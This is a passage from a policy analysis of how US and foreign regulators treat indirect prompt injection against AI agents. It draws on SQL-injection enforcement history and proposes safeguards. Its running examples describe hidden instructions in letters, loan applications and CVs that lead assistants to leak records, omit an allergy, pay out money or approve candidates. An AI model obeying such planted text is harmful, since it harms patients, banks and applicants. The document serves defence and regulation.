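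In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The request gives indirect prompt injection as an example of what can happen when a model reads hostile data. It treats this as one of the "novel risks" of putting a machine-learning model inside an agent, rather than a flaw that agents share with other software.

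NIST asked how to make models more robust against prompt injection, restrict an agent's data and tools, detect incidents once an agent is in use, and reverse its unwanted actions. It also asked whether existing cybersecurity best practices "may not be appropriate" for agents. That is very close to asking whether the current rules have a category for this attack, but asking does not show that NIST thinks they lack one.

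NIST also asked about an agent's interactions with people who aren't using it directly. The writer of the referral letter is one such person, because the letter reaches the clinic's assistant without the writer logging in. But this question was not among the nine that NIST asked respondents to prioritise if they had limited time.

The request is also limited to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. NIST did not want general comments on chatbots, or on tools that retrieve documents but don't act autonomously. The clinic's assistant falls within the request because it can send records and book appointments. A tool that only summarised letters would probably fall outside it, even though it could just as easily leave a penicillin allergy out of a summary.

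The date may matter more to a regulated firm than the questions. A clinic or bank attacked this way after January 2026 will find it hard to argue that it could not have anticipated the attack, because the federal government had already named this type of attack in the Federal Register.

### What the respondents said

The comment period closed on 9 March. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an analysis of the responses, found a consensus that indirect prompt injection was the leading threat and that defences inside the model were insufficient. Anthropic (2026), an AI developer, called the questions urgent. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, expected the public and companies to adopt agents more readily if deeper problems of security and trustworthiness were solved.

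The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing documents to agents instead of creating a separate regime. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who took this position, according to the Technology Policy Institute. They have a financial interest in it, because large companies have already built their compliance programmes around those documents and would have to pay to comply with a second set. The request is also sensible, because existing frameworks already recommend for other software the measures that best contain a successful attack, such as limited permissions and approved recipients.

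Respondents generally regarded agents as different in kind from both traditional software and chatbots. According to the Technology Policy Institute, they usually said this was because agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority and lasting memory, and take many steps at machine speed. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the AI company Perplexity also discussed older weaknesses such as code injection.

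Comparing the attack to older weaknesses helps explain it, but the usual fix for a confused deputy, making it act with its user's permissions, doesn't work here. The clinic's assistant could still send the record with the receptionist's permissions, because the receptionist is allowed to send records. An existing framework can therefore describe the problem, but extending it to AI agents would take more than naming them in each control.

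In May NIST staff published an overview of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents present new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but "will require adaptation" for agents.

This is NIST's summary of what respondents said, not its own assessment of its standards. Many of the respondents were companies that build or sell agents. Several had reasons to defend the existing frameworks, so their agreement that the frameworks need work carries some weight. Respondents asked the government for implementation guidance, better information sharing and support for standards.

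### Standards that NIST has not finished

The most practical of NIST's projects would adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI through "overlays". An overlay selects controls and adjusts them for a particular kind of system. For the clinic's assistant, it might explain how the existing control on limiting access applies to a program that reads letters from strangers.

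NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays:

- assistants built on large language models
- predictive AI
- single agents
- groups of agents
- developers of AI systems

When NIST last updated the page, on 20 October 2026, the only draft text it listed was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, the kind of system least exposed to hidden instructions. A predictive model that estimates the chance of card fraud, for example, receives figures and returns a score, so a sentence telling it to issue a refund would normally have no effect. NIST has only proposals for assistants and agents, which are the most exposed.

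The project is also behind its original schedule. NIST had aimed to publish a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. Even the finished overlays will be optional, so organisations can adopt "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they find useful. An assessor couldn't fail a clinic for ignoring them unless a contract or another rule made them compulsory.

A second project applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework organises security work by outcome and is widely used by American companies. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and was open for comment until the end of January. NIST planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The profile is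 meant to cover both the security of AI systems and the use of AI for defence, so hidden instructions are only a small part of its subject.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI is further along. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is finished. The OECD says it covers both direct and indirect prompt injection and pairs each kind of attack with countermeasures and their limitations. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents and adds an index of those attacks. NIST invited comments until 18 December.

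NIST's taxonomy imposes no requirements, but it could give agencies terms for attacks that their forms don't yet cover. HHS's breach form, for example, has no entry for an attack on an AI system. An agency that wanted to add one could take the term and its definition from the taxonomy. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform other standards, and its index to make individual attacks easier to refer to.

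NIST has also looked at what organisations do after an attack. More than 400 people attended a workshop in May, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on it in November. The report covers gaps in preparedness and response, and lists an update to NIST's main incident response guidelines as future work. It also calls for clearer responsibilities among model developers, the companies that deploy models, and users. If the referral letter made the clinic's assistant leak records, the model developer, the vendor and the clinic would each hold part of the evidence. Until someone settles who must collect it, the clinic would do well to assign that responsibility in its contract.

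Like the OCC, NIST now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it has not altered its earlier documents. Compliance staff who search for only one of the terms will miss some of the relevant texts.

### The admission that no complete fix exists

In a January 2024 report on attacks against machine learning, NIST concluded that "there is no comprehensive or foolproof solution for protecting models against adversarial prompting" (quoted in Willison, 2024). This conclusion applied to both direct and indirect prompt injection. NIST called for more research into whether the proposed defences worked.

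NIST was making an admission about the defences as well as the existence of a threat. Its claim is narrower than David C's view that the problem may be permanent, because NIST described the state of research at the time and left open whether someone would find a solution. Willison also objected that the report wrongly treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, a confusion that could lead a firm to test for dangerous requests and neglect planted instructions.

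The best models have become much more resistant to attacks since 2024, so the statement isn't good evidence of how often attacks succeed now. But the models still fail in some tests, and a complete fix would have to prevent those failures too.

In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel, who showed in the 1930s that some true statements of arithmetic can't be proved from a given set of axioms. NIST presented the result as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof concerns what is possible in principle, so a clinic can't use it to estimate how likely its assistant is to follow instructions hidden in a letter. But it does strengthen the case against relying only on security work done before launch.

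A firm that has taken sensible precautions and still suffers an attack can cite NIST to show that it could not realistically have eliminated the weakness. The same statement counts against a firm that relied on a single filter, because it was public before the firm bought the filter. These statements are about models, so they don't excuse a failure elsewhere in the system, such as a refund service that pays out without checking for a return.

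### Treasury's framework for financial firms

In October 2026, the journalist Reese Watson described frameworks from the US Treasury and NIST in *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*. Treasury had released its framework that February, and NIST had begun work in April on a profile for critical infrastructure. NIST had also published a draft on how to test and evaluate AI systems, with comments open until 6 October.

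Treasury's framework is the most developed of these. More than 100 financial institutions helped produce it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Its 230 control objectives cover subjects including governance, data, validation, monitoring and suppliers. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that it turns NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into more specific guidance for financial firms.

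The US Treasury presents the framework as a practical tool to help firms evaluate and manage AI. It isn't a regulation, so a bank can't be fined merely for missing one of the 230 objectives. But Lowenstein Sandler points out that state regulators look to guidance like this to learn what good practice is. A bank that adopts the framework should check whether any objective would lead it to test its assistant with planted instructions, and add such a test if none does.

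The way the framework scales its controls may leave a risky assistant with too few. A questionnaire measures how far a firm has progressed in adopting AI, and Cooley says the controls are sorted by stage. This spares a small bank with one chatbot from working through all 230. But the danger from a hidden instruction depends on what the assistant can do, not on how many AI systems the bank has. A bank at an early stage could have a single assistant with permission to pay out loans. The OCC's principle of matching controls to the consequences of failure suits this case better.

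Cybersecurity Dive reported that Treasury planned six resources, starting with the framework and a lexicon of AI terms. Grant Thornton lists later ones on explainability, data quality labels, and fraud that uses AI, including how to respond to it and report it. The fraud document may help a bank that finds white text in a bakery's accounts. A data quality label would probably help less, because accurate figures and a hidden instruction could appear on the same page.

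Watson also interviewed Nikhil Goel, an engineer at the security company Theom.ai, who argues that an agent should carry an employee's identity on every request rather than receive a blanket copy of that employee's permissions. Each access decision and log entry could then be traced to an accountable person. This would stop the loan assistant from opening a depositor's account that the loan officer has no right to see.

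It would do less to stop the instruction in the bakery's application. The officer is allowed to read the application and send it to a quick review, so every request the assistant made on the officer's behalf would pass. Those requests would then appear in the log under the name of an officer who never saw the instruction. The rule of thumb that David C quotes is stricter, because it lowers the assistant's permissions to those of whoever wrote the document. Goel's company sells AI governance products, and he has applied for a patent on controls of this kind, so he has a stake in the approach.

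### Financial supervisors abroad

The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which supervises firms in Dubai's international financial centre, published *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper on AI and cyber resilience, in autumn 2026. The paper says agents raise an extra problem because they use connected tools and act under delegated authority. Their risk therefore depends on their access and the controls on their actions, as well as on what the model can do.

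One chapter distinguishes between capability, access and intended authority, which is useful for dealing with hidden instructions. The bank's loan assistant can pay out a loan and has access to the payment system, but nobody intended it to take orders from an applicant. Most access controls check only whether a program has access. A firm that wrote down each agent's intended authority could also check whether the person who requested an action was entitled to.

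The DFSA says the paper is not regulatory guidance and that its suggestions "do not create, change, or signal supervisory requirements". It also says existing frameworks for cybersecurity, operational resilience and third-party risk remain relevant, so a Dubai firm can't treat the paper as an admission that those frameworks have failed.

A British bank has more to go on, because the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority keeps AI within its principles on model risk.

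## Whether general duties are enough

Regulators that haven't named hidden instructions can argue that they don't need to, because general duties already apply. HHS calls the Security Rule technology-neutral. The OCC takes a similar position in its November framework for examiners. In Morrison Foerster's summary, super intelligence "does not change the bank's underlying legal obligations", though it may obscure how they apply.

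The argument that no new category is needed has four premises:

1. Compliance duties protect assets and outcomes, such as patient data or a bank's money, whatever the method of attack.
2. Hidden instructions endanger those assets.
3. Regulators can therefore require a firm to assess the danger and control it.
4. Rules that name techniques date quickly, so naming this one would gain little.

### Duties that cover any attack

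The argument for relying on general duties is partly sound. A clinic has to protect its records from instructions hidden in white text in a letter, just as it has to protect them from burglars, and the rule doesn't need to be amended each time the methods of attack change.

But compliance checkers work from lists and tend to look for what is on them. Card companies once relied on outside vendors to scan merchants' websites, with the general aim of reasonable assurance that the sites were secure. According to an undated report in SC Magazine, Mastercard then required those vendors to be able to detect two particular attacks, including SQL injection. The magazine took this to mean that many approved vendors couldn't test reliably for the flaws on OWASP's list. If so, the general aim had not led those vendors to test reliably for such flaws, and Mastercard had to require specific tests.

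This means a clinic could be in breach for years before anyone found out. The premise can still be true, because a duty can cover an attack that nobody checks for.

### Harm that touches no protected asset

David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that the recruiter's model will approve it for interview. This leaks no data, moves no money and alters no records. The recruiter wastes time on the interview and a better candidate may miss out, but none of the four regimes protects against either harm.

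The missing penicillin allergy is the serious version of this problem because it may fall outside both HIPAA and the device rules. But adding "prompt injection" to HIPAA's definitions would do little to protect this patient. To do that, HHS would have to widen its definition of integrity to cover the accuracy of a new summary, or use its power to bring summary tools back under device rules. The objection is correct, but it is a better argument for extending the list of protected assets than for adding a new category of attack.

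### "Reasonable" when no fix exists

General duties usually require reasonable precautions. Whether a firm took them is easiest to judge when a known remedy exists and the firm didn't use it. Protection against hidden instructions is only partial, so a firm can always ask how much is enough, and no regulator has given a figure.

An American appeals court has already thrown out a data security order that relied on a standard of reasonableness. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had ordered the medical laboratory LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, as quoted in Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable*. According to the case summary in Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the court objected that the order prohibited nothing and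 held the company to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) points out that most of the FTC's existing data security settlements had similar wording, which put their enforceability in doubt too.

The court rejected only the agency's order, and assumed without deciding that negligent security could be an unfair practice. A firm can still break a duty to be reasonable, but the agency may then have to specify what the firm must change. For the clinic, an order not to let the assistant send records to unapproved recipients would probably be specific enough. An order to make the model ignore instructions in letters would also be specific, but nobody could comply with it.

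### What names cost and what they save

Names go out of date. The term "prompt injection" is only four years old, and in autumn 2026 the OCC changed its name for the whole technology. A rule that listed today's attacks could soon lead auditors to look for the wrong things.

Leaving out the names also has a drawback, because firms can't tell what will satisfy an examiner. According to the opinion article in American Banker that criticised SR 26-2, examiners will ask each bank how it monitors, tests and challenges its generative AI, even though the guidance excludes such systems. The bank can choose its own answer but can't know whether it is good enough. If it guesses wrong, it may also bear the loss alone. The article reports that since January 2026 standard policy wording has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and that vendors contractually cap their liability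 at 12 months of fees.

American regulators have already debated whether general duties are enough, over the Safeguards Rule, the FTC's data security rule for financial firms other than banks. In 2021 the FTC kept the rule's general duty and added specific safeguards, including, according to JD Supra, access controls, encryption, multi-factor authentication, testing and incident response. Khan (2021), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, justified the change by citing an "unending chain of damaging data breaches" over the two decades since the FTC first issued the rule.

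Two FTC commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, dissented, warning that the new requirements could divert money from each firm's own risks to "a check-the-box compliance exercise" (quoted in JD Supra). In an earlier dissent, they had suggested explaining the general duty through speeches, testimony, reports and the FTC's reasons for closing investigations. This could work well for hidden instructions. If an agency published an account of a clinic whose precautions it had found adequate, other clinics would probably learn more from it than from a new definition. But the agency needs a case first, and HHS's risk analysis settlements have not yet included one about an AI system.

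The 2021 amendments also weaken the premise that specific terms in a rule soon become outdated, because the FTC named safeguards rather than attacks. Encryption, for example, has outlasted many methods of stealing data. A regulator could likewise require limits on what an AI agent may do while it reads text from an outsider, without predicting how an attacker will word the instructions hidden in it.

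### Hsu's case against the existing categories

Michael Hsu, Acting Comptroller of the Currency until February 2025, criticizes the existing frameworks on different grounds. His September 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre is about category errors, which supervisors make when they put something new into a category that almost fits. He argues that these errors stay hidden until they are expensive. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and regulators treated every AAA-rated investment as low risk, whether it was a sound company's debt or repackaged mortgages. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the usual ways of classifying deposits gave too little weight to whether they were insured, and it was the uninsured depositors who rushed to withdraw their money.

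Banks govern models, software and purchased services separately, but a system such as ChatGPT partly fits all three categories because it calculates outputs from inputs, carries out tasks and comes from an outside supplier. A bank that treats it only as a model will overlook the risks from its actions and its supplier. Hsu argues that applying all three frameworks could also be a mistake if none of them addresses the features specific to AI.

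The loan assistant that paid the bakery shows how this could happen. Model validators test the assistant's summaries on ordinary applications. The IT department reviews the code that connects the assistant to the payment system and finds no bugs, and the purchasing team checks the vendor's finances and certificates. Each group has done its job, but none has asked who can write the text that the assistant reads.

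Hsu describes three approaches a bank might take. The last column applies them to the loan assistant.

| Approach | What the bank does | Likely effect on the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Shoehorn | Puts AI through one or more existing processes, perhaps with a committee to coordinate them | Each department tests its own part, and planted instructions depend on the committee thinking of them |
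| Integrate | Starts from the particular use, then adapts and combines the frameworks that overlap there | One review covers the summaries, the power to pay and the vendor together |
| First principles | Builds a separate framework for AI, with elements of all three | Tests with planted instructions can be standard from the start, but the other rules still apply |

He doesn't pick one, because banks differ too much and the technology changes too fast. He urges banks and supervisors to focus on outcomes and to revisit their choice often. This brings him closer to the defenders of general duties, who also want rules defined by outcome. He distrusts fixed processes that stand in for outcomes, and he thinks standard model validation cannot be applied to generative AI without changes.

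The usual objection to the first-principles approach is that a separate regime adds cost and overlap. The loan assistant would still have to follow the rules on customer information, suppliers and consumer credit, so the bank might document the same payment limit several times for different reviewers. Wilson and Phillips made a related complaint about the Safeguards Rule, warning against "a costly one-size-fits-all approach", though they were discussing data security in general. Hsu shares some of this concern and worries that burdensome methods designed by the largest banks could become the standard that small banks have to meet.

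A separate regime would also have to define the AI it covers, which SR 26-2 does not do for the systems it leaves out.

The OCC's November framework is close to what Hsu calls integration. It adds AI considerations to the existing areas of control, and suggests that a bank could classify each use partly by "transfer of agency", roughly how much of the decision the bank has handed over. This seems the best of the three approaches for hidden instructions, because the weakness comes from combining the model, the payment tool and the applicant's documents. But it improves on the shoehorn approach only if somebody is responsible for that combination.

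### How SQL injection got its name into the rules

Both arguments can be tested against the history of SQL injection, which fell under general duties before rules named it. The FTC's complaint against the clothing company Guess, *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc* (2003), gives the early dates. Security experts had been warning about such attacks since at least 1997, free defences were available in 1998, and reports of successful attacks began in 2000. Guess's website was vulnerable from at least October 2000, and in February 2002 a visitor used SQL injection to read customers' credit card numbers.

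The FTC had no rule that listed SQL injection, but it could still bring a case against Guess. The company had told customers that it always stored their card details in an unreadable, encrypted format and that it had security measures in place. The FTC alleged that both claims were misleading because Guess had failed to test its site or protect it against "commonly known or reasonably foreseeable attacks".

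Petco, a pet supplies chain, settled similar charges in November 2004. It had promised that customers' information was "strictly shielded from unauthorized access". The FTC required it to set up a comprehensive security programme and have an independent auditor check the programme every two years. The court later refused to enforce this kind of general order against LabMD.

The same young programmer, Jacks, discovered both flaws and so prompted both investigations, according to Information Security News. Jacks counted more than 200,000 exposed card numbers at Guess. Petco found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw in its site. The FTC could therefore act on a weakness with no known crime victims, which most incident reporting rules would not cover.

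These cases are good evidence for general duties, with two reservations. The FTC's charges depended on promises the companies had chosen to make. The Guess complaint came six years after the first warnings and relied on an outsider who could test the site from a web browser and see the result immediately. Someone who mails a clinic a letter containing hidden instructions can't see the summary the clinic's assistant writes, so regulators should expect fewer tips about hidden instructions.

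Version 1.0 of PCI DSS, which named SQL injection, is dated 15 December 2004, the day public comments on the Petco settlement closed. Visa held the copyright in that version, and the PCI Security Standards Council now maintains the standard. Version 1.0 required merchants to prevent common coding vulnerabilities, including "injection flaws (e.g., SQL injection)", and referred them to OWASP's list of the ten most critical. This made a list from a non-profit group with no enforcement power part of a contract with penalties. Prompt injection now heads OWASP's list for language model applications, so it could become part of a binding standard in the same way.

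Injection flaws are still in the standard more than twenty years later, so a well-chosen name can last, but naming the attack didn't end it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2008) reported that the FTC, in its case against the clothing company Life is good, again alleged a failure to use "simple, free or low-cost" defences against SQL injection. Dissent (2009), in *FTC enforcement of data protection*, counted 25 businesses the FTC had charged over data security since 2001, and listed failures to stop simple, well-known attacks such as SQL injection among the main types.

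In 2008, criminals broke into Heartland, a large card processor. *Heartland Payment Systems* (2010), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, identifies the method as SQL injection. PCI DSS had named that attack for more than three years before the break-in, but this did not prevent it. Heartland said that it had been certified as compliant in each of the previous five years, most recently in April 2008, a month before the intruders reached its payment processing system. Visa blamed a lack of continuing vigilance and removed the company from its list of compliant providers.

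David C puts the peak of SQL injection at around 2010 and attributes its later decline to better defaults and approaches that followed a decade of breaches. Naming the flaw probably helped, because it gave assessors something to look for and developers a reason to learn the fix. The history doesn't show how much of the decline came from compliance and how much from programming tools that made safe queries easier to write than unsafe ones.

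### Whether the path can repeat

All three FTC cases relied on an easy remedy being available. The FTC said Guess had ignored "simple, publicly available measures", and used much the same words about Petco and Life is good. There is no equivalent of the parameterised query for hidden instructions, so nobody could accuse the clinic or the boot shop of failing to use one.

A regulator could still write a convincing complaint about the missing safeguards around the model. It might allege that the clinic never tested its assistant with letters containing planted instructions, let it send records to any address, and left the sending tool on while the assistant read material from strangers. The missing precautions are well known and don't require a breakthrough in AI. They would limit the harm without making the model harder to fool, and a court could reasonably ask for no more than that.

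The FTC's theory of broken promises may apply even better to vendors. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. One successful planted instruction could disprove a vendor's advertised claim of complete protection, much as one visitor disproved Guess's claim about encryption. The FTC could challenge such a claim without any new category.

Better defaults are harder to reproduce, but some research suggests how. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on limiting the attack through design. Their system plans its steps from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside material. That material can then supply values for those steps but can't add new ones, which is about as close as anyone has come to a parameterised query for agents.

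At the clinic, the receptionist asks the assistant to summarise a letter and book the patient in. The plan contains only those two steps, so the white text can't add one that sends a record elsewhere. It could still make the summary omit the allergy, because a model has to read the letter to summarise it. The design is also less flexible, since a receptionist could no longer say "do whatever this letter asks" and expect the assistant to work out the steps as it reads.

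If makers of agent software adopted such designs as their default, leaks caused by hidden instructions might become rare, as SQL injection did, while false summaries remained. Guess faced its complaint six years after the first warnings about SQL injection. If hidden instructions followed the same timeline, counting from 2022, the first comparable case would come in 2028, but one precedent is weak evidence for a forecast. David C fears that the rest of the pattern will repeat too, and that firms will build AI into most of their applications before learning about the weakness from a wave of breaches.

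### What a workable category would contain

A useful category could start from the weakness that any content a model reads may act as a command. It would not depend on whether a sentence counts as software, an injection flaw or an input to a model. The duties would then apply to things that people and ordinary software can control.

| Duty attaches to | What the rule would require | What an assessor could check at the clinic |
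|---|---|---|
| Permissions | While the model reads outside material, it can do only what the material's author could do, unless the firm documents an exception | Whether the assistant can send a record while a test letter is open |
| Origin of content | The firm records who could have written or altered each source | Whether the list includes faxes, calendar invitations and scanned forms |
| Consequential acts | A person or an independent system approves anything costly or hard to reverse | Whether a planted instruction can get past the approval step |
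| Logs | The firm keeps what the model read, where it came from and what the model tried to do | Whether staff can trace one booking back to the letter behind it |

Defenders of general duties can object that most of this is old. In 2004, PCI DSS already required logs to show the origin of each event. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) discusses a requirement meant to ensure that merchants inspect input from "untrusted environments". Limited permissions are even older. The objection is largely right, and it also suggests that the category would be easy to adopt. A regulator could add it as a set of named safeguards under an existing general duty, as the FTC did in 2021, or NIST could put it in the overlays it has yet to finish. The rule is new mainly in how it treats origin. A conventional log would list the assistant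 as the origin of a leaked record, but an investigator needs to know about the letter.

Another objection is that the category covers too much, because every language model reads something. A shop that uses a chatbot to edit its newsletter shouldn't need a bank's paperwork. David C offers a way to scale the duties by asking what is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. In the newsletter case, an attacker could do very little. But the test would also rate a program that only writes summaries as harmless, because it has no tools, even if a doctor relied on those summaries to prescribe penicillin. The rule would have to treat a person's reliance on the output as a kind of permission, like access to a tool.

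It is also hard to track where text came from. Suppose the assistant summarises the referral letter and files the summary in the patient's record. When it reads the summary a month later, the stranger's words look like the clinic's own. To prevent this, the label has to follow the text into every copy and summary. Strict labelling would soon mark most of the clinic's records as outside material, and the assistant would lose nearly all its permissions. Staff could check and clear documents, but they would then have more to approve.

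Approval has its own well-known weakness, fatigue. The OCC's framework distinguishes people who approve each action before it happens from people who monitor the system and can step in. Morrison Foerster reports that the choice may depend on factors such as how reversible the actions are and how many there are. The number matters a great deal. If the boot shop's agent requests 300 refunds a day and one request in 3,000 is fraudulent, the reviewer sees a fraudulent one about every ten days. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99.97% of the time, and the records would show a human decision for every refund.

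The shop could require approval only for amounts above $300, which might leave a handful of requests a day. Attackers would then learn to ask for $299, so ordinary software would also have to cap the total. The approval screen should show the reviewer the warehouse's record of returns instead of the agent's explanation. If software can check that record directly, it will usually do so more reliably than a tired employee, and the reviewer can focus on cases without one.

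Logs are less controversial, and they can help firms stop attacks as well as investigate them. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed attempts to use a tool may give early warning. This helps only if someone reviews the logs, which a firm that keeps them just to comply may not do.

The category could also become outdated if researchers find a way to separate instructions from data. Firms would then be guarding against content acting as a command when it no longer could. A sensible rule would let a firm exempt a source by showing that its contents can't change what the system does. The clinic might be able to show this for sending records, if its assistant fixed its plan before opening the letter, but not yet for the summary. Vendors would no doubt be quick to claim the exemption, so the assessor would need to test each claim with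 planted instructions before accepting it.
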